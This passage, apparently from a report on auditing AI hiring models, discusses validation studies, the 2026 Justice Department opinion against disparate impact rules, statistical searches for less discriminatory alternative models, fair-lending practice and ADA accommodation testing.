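A model trained on ratings like these has the same defects, and more data only makes it reproduce the supervisors' tastes more precisely. The company should prefer outcomes that depend less on a supervisor's opinion, such as the share of complaints an employee resolves. Even these outcomes can mislead if managers give men the easier customers.

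A model may also find a trait that correlates with good performance but isn't part of the job. In 2018 the employment lawyer Mark Girouard told Quartz about a résumé tool whose two best predictors of performance were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. With 1,000 unrelated features, about 50 will correlate significantly with performance by chance, so a developer has to test the finished model on employees whose records it never used. That check removes accidents like the name Jared, but it might not remove lacrosse if the sport stands in for a well-off family and supervisors favor people from such families.

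Alabama made a more ordinary version of this argument in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). The state required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. It argued that height and weight are related to strength. The Supreme Court replied that the state had offered no evidence of this, and that if it needed strong guards it could test strength directly. An auditor can likewise suggest that a vendor test directly for the skill a job requires. For example, a company that wants staff who write clearly can read applicants' writing, so it has little reason to infer their ability from the college they attended.

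Finally, a model can work only for the larger group without the overall correlation showing it. Suppose the correlation among the company's employees is 0.35 for the 200 men and 0.05 for the 100 women. If the two groups have similar average scores and ratings, the overall correlation is about 0.25, the figure in the company's study. The difference between the groups is significant (z is about 2.5), and the women's result is compatible with no relationship. The company would have almost no evidence that it should use the model to reject women, even though it would have decent evidence that the model can choose between men.

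Even when scores correlate equally well with performance in both groups, one group may perform better than the other at the same score. Under the Guidelines, a procedure is unfair when a group's lower scores don't correspond to lower performance. Raghavan and Kim recommend comparing the groups' performance at equal scores, which requires far more data than calculating a single correlation.

### Published evidence on AI screening tools

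Outsiders have little evidence of this kind for the tools that employers use now. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well pymetrics's scores predicted performance. The audits New York City requires don't cover validity, so an employer can comply without learning whether its tool works.

A large experiment from 2025 comes closer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Per applicant, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. Since the last two figures are nearly equal, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those who started after a human one.

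The experiment is good evidence that an AI interviewer can gather information that leads to more hires without raising early turnover. But human recruiters read the results and made every hiring decision, so the experiment doesn't validate an AI score. Staying in the job for thirty days is also a weak measure of performance.

Vendors and employers may have better studies that they don't publish, and their lawyers have reasons to discourage publication. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises employers to have counsel direct their analysis so they can keep it confidential as legal advice. Confidentiality protects an employer whose study has unfavorable results, but it also means an outside auditor can't tell a tool with weak validation from one with none.

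### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's disparate impact rules, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The argument starts from equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that bars the government from discriminating by race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law that burdens one race more than another violates this guarantee only if challengers show a discriminatory purpose.

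The Office adds that the government may not push private employers into discrimination that it couldn't practice itself. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its results by race. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. The Office also repeatedly cites Justice Scalia's concurrence, in which he predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

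The Office reads Title VII's disparate impact provisions narrowly enough that they remain valid, treating them as a way to detect intentional discrimination that nobody can prove directly. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Congress had amended that Act to reach discriminatory results, but under the Court's reading it applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intent.

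The Office then sets three limits on liability:

- An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- The person who complains must identify the particular practice and plausibly allege, from the start of the lawsuit, that it causes the disparity.
- That person must also prove that an alternative with less impact would work equally well, taking cost into account.

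Under the first limit, only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability. The Office treats ordinary selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", including background checks, SAT scores, aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over requirements of the last two kinds.

The Office responds by pointing to Duke Power's history of segregation, which it argues created "at least a serious risk" of intentional discrimination. This is persuasive as history, but the Court ruled against the company without finding a discriminatory purpose.

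### The reply and the case law

On July 1, former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The former officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, words that describe an effect rather than a motive. They object that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. They also say the Office offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions.

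The presumption of job-relatedness is the weakest part of the opinion. If a court presumed that the company's model was job related, the rejected applicants would have to prove that it was not, which is close to the *Wards Cove* rule that Congress reversed in 1991.

The Office has firmer support for its claim that employers don't always need a formal study. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted a ban on hiring methadone users because it served safety and efficiency, even though those goals didn't require the ban for every job. In *Watson* (1988), four justices wrote that employers need not produce formal validation studies, even to defend standardized tests. Both decisions came before *Wards Cove*, so they are part of the law that Congress said it was restoring. That law also includes the much stricter decisions in *Albemarle* and *Dothard*, so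 Congress directed courts back to conflicting precedents. In *Dothard*, the Court said that a practice with a discriminatory effect must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance".

The Office also quotes *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which gave defendants "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies". That was a housing case, and the Fair Housing Act has no clause that requires a practice to be "job related for the position in question". The Court warned there that the Title VII framework "may not transfer exactly" to housing, and the Office has to apply reasoning from housing law to employment.

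Some lower courts have gone further than the Guidelines. The transit police in Philadelphia required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of men passed, compared with about 12% of women. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a cut-off with this effect must measure the minimum qualifications for the job. The transit agency won in 2002. Its evidence showed that people who passed the run succeeded at a set of policing tasks 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed, a gap that few hiring models could match.

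The constitutional argument is right that an employer that can't afford validation may find it cheaper to adjust its results until the disparity disappears. But an employer with a sound validation study has less reason to do this, because it can keep a test despite its effect. In New Haven, for example, the consultants who wrote the city's exam had interviewed officers and observed them on duty, and the Supreme Court found that this work left no real doubt that the exam was job related. If the city had trusted its own validation, it would have had no reason to throw out the results. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) adds that the threat of liability has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously.

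### If a rational purpose is enough

The choice of standard would decide most cases about models. The table applies four readings of the standard to the company's study, in which the correlation was 0.25 overall and 0.05 for women.

| Reading of the defense | What the company must show | Would its study succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lanning* | The cut-off marks the minimum ability the job requires | No, because the study doesn't test the cut-off |
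| Uniform Guidelines | Scores predict important parts of the job, fairly for each group | Doubtful, because of the result for women |
| *Watson*, four justices | The model has a clear relationship to the job, with or without a formal study | Probably |
| Office of Legal Counsel | The model plausibly serves a valid business purpose | Yes, and the company wouldn't need a study |

On the last reading, an auditor's measurement of validity would no longer matter to liability. A written explanation that the model looks for experience with customers might be enough for the defense. The result for women, the study's most important finding, would have no bearing on it.

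The auditor would look more for signs of intent, such as whether the company changed the cut-off after seeing who passed, whether it knew that the model barely worked for women, and whether anyone can explain why a given feature is in the model. A feature such as a first name might still fail as arbitrary. But a lenient court could accept almost any correlation as a rational basis, and machine-learning models are very good at finding correlations. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns of systems that reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. An employer would probably struggle to defend such a reason as rational, but it might not have to if the court presumes that the system is job-related.

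The company has reasons to validate its model whichever reading prevails. A study costs little compared with years of interviewing the wrong people, and good evidence of validity is also good evidence against a claim of intentional discrimination. An auditor should report the correlations, the outcome measured and the results for each group, and leave the choice of legal standard to the lawyers. A statement that the model "meets business necessity" would be out of date as soon as a court changed the test.

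### The federal position in late 2026

The federal government had stopped using disparate impact before the opinion appeared. Bloomberg Government reported that an executive order of April 2025 led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since dropped it too. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind, with immediate effect, its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had applied disparate impact to one of the most common forms of screening.

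Agencies are dropping the Guidelines one by one. OPM removed them from the rules for federal hiring effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis (2026), but kept the requirement that federal selection procedures be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that buys a screening model therefore still needs something like a validation study, but the study no longer has to follow the 1978 Guidelines.

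The EEOC has split its rescission of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in two. The National Law Review reports that the agency planned a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, to withdraw the parts that interpret Title VII, including the validation standards. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, covers the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity. By October the rescission was under review at the White House. The dates are targets, so anyone who relies on the Guidelines will need to check the Federal Register for a final rule. The EEOC has said that its withdrawal wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and the Labor Department's copy was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June.

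The opinion binds federal agencies, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains, but Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* notes that it is "not, on its own, a change in the law". Courts must still follow Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions, and rejected applicants can sue without the EEOC's support. The Office declined to address age discrimination, so its opinion doesn't cover the age claim against Workday. State agencies enforce their own laws, and New Jersey's rules require employers to show considerably more than a rational purpose.

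If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose a recognized way to prove their defense with a study that met the 1978 standards, and each side's expert will argue over what counts as adequate. Judges may well keep using the same principles, because the Supreme Court applied an earlier version of them in *Albemarle* and psychologists still teach most of them. A company that deletes its validation records in the meantime could end up like Duke Power, with only an executive's opinion to explain a disparity.

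## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if a company proves that its hiring model is job related, rejected applicants can win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. When the practice was a written test, applicants had to find or design another test and persuade a court that it would work. A developer can train thousands of versions of a model from the same records, so alternatives are much easier to find, at least for whoever holds the records.

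### Equally accurate models

Many models can predict an outcome about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for discrimination law. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, so they may select different shares of men and women.

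Suppose a vendor tests a hiring model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose job performance the vendor knows. Half of each group perform well. Rejected applicants contest the model, and the vendor trains two alternatives, A and B.

| | Contested model | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Good men rejected | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Good women rejected | 175 | 147 | 135 |
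| Unsuitable people selected | 135 | 158 | 185 |
| Men selected | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Women selected | 370 | 416 | 450 |
| Impact ratio | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Alternative A makes 400 mistakes, the same number as the contested model, but rejects 28 fewer women who would perform well. Alternative B selects 80 more women than the contested model and makes 20 more mistakes.

### What counts as equally effective

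Courts have not settled how good an alternative must be. Black and colleagues found that some lower courts require it to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. In a 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel took the stricter view and also considered cost. Under that view, Alternative A may qualify and Alternative B probably doesn't.

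Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.009, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), so B's shortfall of 0.01 is barely more than one standard error. Because the vendor ran both models on the same people, a better test is to compare the models only on the people they disagree about. To produce the figures in the table, B and the contested model must disagree on at least 100 people. If they disagree on 100, the contested model is right on 60 and B on 40, which gives a z of 20 / √100 = 2.0. If they disagree on 400, the split is 210 to 190 and z is only 1.0.

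B could still be less accurate even if z is low. With 400 disagreements, the 95% interval runs from B being 3 percentage points less accurate to 1 point more accurate. Almost any alternative would look equally accurate on a small test set, and a very large one would reveal losses too small to matter. The vendor should therefore decide before the search how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, based on the consequences of mistakes.

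Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because it gives the same weight to rejecting a good applicant and selecting an unsuitable one. Alternative A selects 23 more unsuitable applicants than the contested model and rejects 23 fewer good ones. If selecting an unsuitable applicant costs the employer twice as much as rejecting a good one, A is worse for the employer despite its equal accuracy. A selects 46 more people in total, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to raise A's cut-off and compare the models again.

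These are legitimate objections, but a company could also invent requirements until no alternative met them all. Black and colleagues would make the company justify its definition of performance as part of its business necessity defense.

### Running the search

The developer first chooses a performance measure and decides how much loss of performance is acceptable. They then train many candidate models, varying the inputs, the settings, the treatment of missing data or the outcome the model predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on US tax audits in which researchers reduced the disparity without any new data by having their models predict how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

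The developer then plots each candidate's performance against its disparity and drops any candidate if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining candidates form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier. In the example, the developer drops the contested model because Alternative A has the same accuracy and a higher ratio. A and B both stay on the curve, and choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity.

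The last step is to test the chosen model on fresh data, because the more candidates a developer tests, the more chance inflates the best result. If 100 candidates all had a true ratio of 0.74 and the vendor tested each on a separate sample of 2,000 people, the highest measured ratio would be about 0.84, higher than A's. The effect is usually smaller when the vendor tests the candidates on the same people, because their sampling errors are correlated.

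In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured how much of a reduction in the gap in selection rates persists on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another.

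On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen model had a smaller gap than the average candidate for every type of model. The reduction was 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression, and 1.0 or less for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests also performed slightly better, while logistic regression performed slightly worse.

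The search did not significantly reduce disparity on German Credit, a much smaller dataset where the models had little disparity to begin with. The candidate it chose had the smallest gap on the new data at most 1.75% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 at random. Black and colleagues' claim that developers can "almost certainly" find a less discriminatory model therefore seems too strong for small datasets, at least with a search this simple.

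Another technique leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested it on data from lending, health care, education and other fields. It narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases that started with a large one. Each of the other five narrowed too when Narla either set the cut-offs on held-out data or excluded very small groups, so measurement error may explain those failures. In cases that started nearly equal, the technique widened the gap in 3 of 4. Title VII bans separate cut-offs on employment tests, so the technique can't be used for them.

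### What a search can and cannot find

Laufer and colleagues show that good results on existing data are not enough to make a model a less discriminatory alternative. A rule could select everyone in the old records who turned out well, and every new applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing among new applicants. A complex model can do nearly the same by memorizing its training records.

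They therefore propose a reasonableness standard. An alternative must be reasonably projected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If a plaintiff offers a huge neural network in place of a simple formula, the court should ask whether its advantage will last. A developer would normally check this on fresh data, but in a lawsuit both sides have usually seen all the data. A court could ask a neutral expert to hold back the newest applications, but the expert could use them to measure only the disparity, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

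Judging a developer in hindsight can also be unfair. Suppose two models looked identical before release, the company picked one, and a year of applications showed that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues would judge the company's conduct on the data it had at the time. The later data gives the best forecast for deciding which model the company should use from now on.

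Companies may argue that any reduction in disparity must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only for models that are already extremely good. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate (the share of good applicants it selects) minus λ times its false positive rate (the share of unsuitable applicants it selects), where λ reflects the cost of selecting an unsuitable person. A rule with equal selection rates and no loss of utility exists whenever the original model's utility is at or below

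U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and unsuitable applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who are good, with b₁ the higher. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 50% of the men and 40% of the women are good, and λ is 1. A perfect model would select 500 men and 400 women. The way to equalize the numbers that loses the least utility is to also select 100 unsuitable women, out of 1,100 unsuitable applicants overall, which lowers utility from 1 to 0.91. A model that judges 80% of good applicants and 80% of unsuitable ones correctly has a utility of 0.6, so the limit doesn't affect it.

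The proof shows that a trade-off isn't mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't help anyone find a better model. It relies on rules that correctly identify who will do well, and a résumé may not contain enough information to build such a rule.

A company might also object that the least discriminatory model is too hard to compute. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also give an efficient method that gets as close to the best answer as the user likes, assuming full knowledge of the population. A company therefore has little excuse for missing a large improvement, though it shouldn't lose a case because the plaintiff found a tiny one.

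Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) proposed a more systematic search than training random variations. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and limits both kinds of error. It states the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. If the software solves the program completely, it proves that no linear model does better on the dataset used. This would be valuable evidence for a company that found no alternative, but the proof covers only that dataset, so the result still needs checking on new data.

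### A plaintiff without the data

All these methods need data that the plaintiff rarely has. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical person contesting a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. She can't afford to train a comparable model or collect enough interviews, and the developer refuses to share its data or model because they are trade secrets. The applicants suing Workday have met similar obstacles.

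Cen and colleagues propose a way for a plaintiff to prove that a better model exists without building it. She would train small models, measure the trade-off between disparity and performance, and use the resulting curve to predict the one for models as large as the contested model. If the contested model falls well short of the predicted curve, the developer could have reduced the disparity without losing performance.

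They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. They measure disparity as the gap between the two groups' average predictions. Their formula for the lowest loss at a gap of Δ is

loss(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + S(Δ),

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training examples. S(Δ) is a closed-form expression, meaning that she can calculate it directly, and it contains three more constants. Only the terms with N and D depend on the size of the model and its training data. Larger models and datasets therefore move the whole curve down without changing its shape, which is why small models can reveal it.

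The plaintiff gets one point on the curve by training a small model with a penalty for disparity, and she gets more points by varying the penalty. The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say as few as seven small models could be enough. She would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the sizes of the contested model and its training set, all of which might have to come from the defendant.

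Seven models would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because a formula with seven constants can often fit seven points even if it is wrong. Cen and colleagues recommend using more. In their own test, they used 100 penalty settings, with three training runs for each. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The formula fitted the results well, but so did several sets of constants within it. They have not yet tried the formula on real applicants.

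The mathematics also depends on three strong assumptions: apart from chance, the outcomes of two people with the same features differ only by a fixed amount that depends on their group; the best models fit both groups equally well in a particular sense; and the features are unrelated to group membership. The formula still worked on the artificial data, which broke the last assumption. But the theory allows a model to use each person's group as an input, which an employer generally can't do, so the predicted curve may include models that would be unlawful.

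Under these assumptions the formula gives an upper bound on the loss, so better models than it predicts may exist, which is why Cen and colleagues call the method conservative. They suggest that a plaintiff might make it less conservative by fitting the curve below all the observed points. A judge might not accept a predicted curve as proof of an alternative that the employer refused to adopt. It is more realistic to use the curve to support a request for the developer's data.

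### Who should do the search

Under Title VII, the person who complains must prove that an alternative exists. Black and colleagues want companies to search for one too, before they use a model. They argue that a model can't be "necessary" if the company could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity. Developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so comparing disparities at the same time would usually take little extra work.

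Courts and regulators have differed on whether the employer or the complaining party must look for a less discriminatory alternative. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer must show there was no acceptable alternative. In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court described the search as the complaining party's task, and Congress largely followed that approach in 1991. But the Uniform Guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of a validation study, and in 2006 another appeals court still treated alternatives as part of the employer's defense.

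Black and colleagues would require a company to obtain or estimate demographic data, measure disparities before and after release, search for alternatives, and have a process for adopting them. The company would have to document why it stopped searching. A larger disparity would justify a more expensive search, and money already spent on the existing model would not be an excuse. A plaintiff could still win by finding an alternative the company had missed.

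This argument is hard to win in court because the text of Title VII deals with business necessity and alternatives separately. Federal housing officials rejected a similar burden in 2013 because it would require defendants to prove a negative. The policy case for a duty to search is still strong. A company that never searches has no alternative to refuse, so under the current rule it can benefit from not looking.

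A duty to search could backfire if every rejected candidate model became evidence against the company. Black and colleagues treat a rejected model as possible proof that the company knew of a better one. But experiments by Laufer and colleagues show that even a company that searches honestly can reject the model that later turns out to have the smallest disparity. Judging the company by the results it had when it chose a model would protect honest searches without excusing a company that ignored a clear improvement.

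### Is choosing a model for its racial effects disparate treatment?

The objection to any search comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case over New Haven's discarded promotion exams. The Supreme Court held that, to discard the results, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used them. The city argued that giving more weight to the oral part of the exam would have helped some Black candidates. The Court found no good evidence that the new weights would be equally valid, and warned that changing them after the fact because of race might be unlawful.

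A critic could apply the same reasoning to models. If a company replaces one model with another because more Black applicants pass the new one, some white applicants who would have passed are now rejected, and race was the reason for the change. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument that disparate impact law pushes employers to adjust their results by race would support this criticism.

Black and colleagues reply that the company isn't making a decision about any individual because of race. Each candidate model applies the same rule to everyone, and the company chooses between them by considering only their overall effects. They distinguish this from the admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which could give an individual applicant an advantage because of race. They accept that training a model to equalize selection rates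 may raise legal concerns.

*Ricci* partly supports their position. The Court said that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. In New Haven, the candidates had already studied for and taken the exam. Before a model's release, nobody has earned a place under it, and the results of the version the company would otherwise have used may be due to a random seed. Choosing a model like Alternative A at that stage is therefore much easier to defend than switching after the company has notified the successful applicants. Alternative B is harder to defend, because the company would be choosing a somewhat less accurate model for its effect on one group.

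### What lenders do

Banks have been searching for less discriminatory alternatives longer than most employers have, because federal examiners expected them to. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about the practice for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Every participant at a lender covered by fair lending law described a compliance team, but the lenders' searches varied greatly.

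The most common method was "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and checks the disparity again. This works poorly for complex models, which can often reconstruct the missing input from the others. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one within 1% to 2% of the original model's performance. A lender with a 2% tolerance would accept Alternative B. With a 1% tolerance, the decision would depend on whether the lender meant one percentage point or 1% of the original accuracy of 0.80.

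Other lenders accepted no loss of performance. One participant described modelers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. No test set of realistic size could measure a difference that small. Another participant said that lenders let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The question is fair, although a lender may tolerate a temporary decline and still not want a model that performs worse from the start.

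Many lenders also kept demographic data from the people who built the models, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer said that modelers might learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis that would help them decide how. Another lender gave its modelers a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could use it, so that they couldn't work out the demographic data from repeated tests.

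Interview participants said that regulators' examinations motivated searches for less discriminatory alternatives more than lawsuits did. Some searches served mainly to produce documents for an examiner, and one bank often skipped the statistical tests because it considered its inputs standard. The interviews didn't cover smaller lenders, and participants may have described their employers' practices too favorably.

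The best-documented disagreement over an alternative involves Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of inputs and different settings, as Black and colleagues recount in their paper on the duty to search. The monitor treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's performance.

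The monitor found several alternatives that met this standard, but Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The work took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Black and colleagues see this as a reason to make companies search earlier. It is also a reason to agree on the acceptable loss of accuracy before the search begins. The monitor's standard also has the weakness described above, since a smaller test set would have widened the range and allowed a worse alternative to pass.

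### Regulation B in 2026

The federal rule behind much of this work has changed. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977, it had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on April 22, 2026, that removes this language effective July 21. The new text states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

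Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If the people interviewed about fair lending were right that examiners drove the search for alternatives, many lenders will probably search less.

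The rule doesn't amend the Act, and Black and colleagues note in their study of lenders that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact claims. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules.

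Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that help lenders test their models, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C. on May 27. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If the courts reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, a lender that stops searching now could still face a disparate impact claim over the same model.

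## Testing for reasonable accommodation

A less discriminatory alternative replaces a practice for every applicant, but disability law can also require an employer to make an exception for one person while keeping the practice in place. To test whether an employer meets that duty, an auditor has to follow what happens after an applicant asks for help, and selection rates contain almost none of that information.

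### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers employers with fifteen or more employees. It requires them to make reasonable accommodations and forbids them to reject someone because she needs one. It also restricts tests and criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" (text from govinfo, the government's publishing site). Employers must also choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested, and not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.

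The words "an individual" in the ADA let an applicant rely on a test's effect on her alone, which the disparate impact provisions of Title VII do not.

The employer's defense is also narrower. Under the Act, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and also that a reasonable accommodation would not enable the person to perform as required. A good validation study is therefore not enough. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) gives the example of a company that requires applicants to score 90% on a memory game. The game may measure memory well for most people, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory can't play it.

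An accommodation usually begins with a request. According to the same guidance, an applicant only has to tell the employer that a medical condition may make the test difficult. She doesn't have to mention the ADA or use the phrase "reasonable accommodation". If she instead tells the vendor that runs the test, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably still responsible. When the disability or the need isn't obvious, the employer may ask for medical documents, which it must keep confidential and store apart from her personnel file. The two sides then look for a change that would work. The employer has to respond promptly, but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

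Undue hardship means significant difficulty or expense, judged against the employer's size, finances and type of work. Suppose a human captioner for an interview costs $300. A company with thousands of employees could hardly call that a hardship, but a firm with fifteen might have an argument if it needed captioners often. No employer has to lower its production standards or drop an essential part of the job.

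EPIC's *U.S. Agencies Release Guidance Documents About ADA Compliance for Employers Using Algorithms* (2022) reported that the Justice Department and the EEOC published separate guidance on algorithms and disability in hiring on the same day. The EEOC took its document off its website in January 2025, after the change of administration, though civil rights groups keep copies online. The removal didn't change employers' duties, because the document had no legal force of its own and the ADA is the same as before. But employers lost a set of official examples, several of which applied closely to video interviews and games.

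Title VII also uses "undue hardship" for religious accommodation, but with a different meaning. For decades, many courts followed a line in a 1977 Supreme Court decision and let employers refuse any request that cost more than a trivial amount. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which involved a mail carrier who would not work on Sundays for religious reasons, the Court unanimously rejected that reading. An employer must now show that the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. The Court declined to adopt the ADA's standard, so an auditor should log religious and disability requests separately. For most selection software, the difference will seldom decide a case. If an applicant can't take an online test on Saturday because of her Sabbath, the employer would struggle to show that opening it on Sunday would be an undue hardship under either standard.

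### Why an impact ratio can't measure this duty

Suppose the company hiring customer-service staff adds a timed video interview, and 2,000 people take it. Of these, 200 have a disability, including 10 who stammer. The company advances half of the applicants without a disability, half of the disabled applicants who don't stammer, and none of those who do. The selection rate for disabled applicants is 47.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.95. The ratio is close to 1 even though no one who stammers advanced, because they make up only a twentieth of the disabled group.

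A separate ratio for people who stammer would reveal the problem here, but only because ten of them applied and the auditor knew who they were. About 1% of adults stammer, and many other conditions are rarer. If three applicants stammer and all three fail an interview that half of applicants pass, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. People with the same diagnosis may also need different accommodations. The EEOC wrote in its guidance that "each disability is unique." For example, one person who stammers may need more time, while another would rather write.

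Many applicants also don't disclose a disability. The American Foundation for the Blind found in 2022 that some people don't request accommodations before they have the job, in part because they fear a refusal or a bad reaction. Employers' records then include them among the applicants without disabilities, which tends to make any gap between the two groups look smaller.

Differences between groups are hard to measure even with a survey designed to reach disabled people. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), the foundation's latest report, analyzed answers from 362 people who had recently looked for work, 251 of them disabled. Among those who described an automated test or interview, 14 disabled candidates (10%) and 3 others (5%) ran out of time, and 21 disabled candidates (15%) and 3 others (5%) had some other trouble. The percentages imply roughly 140 disabled and 60 nondisabled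 respondents. With groups this size, the difference in running out of time could easily be chance (z is about 1.2), and the difference in other trouble is borderline (z is about 2.0). The survey didn't include a question about who had received an accommodation.

Even complete data on every applicant's health would not make the impact ratio a reliable test for reasonable accommodation. If an employer ignores an email from one applicant who needs captions, it may have broken the law, but its impact ratio will barely change.

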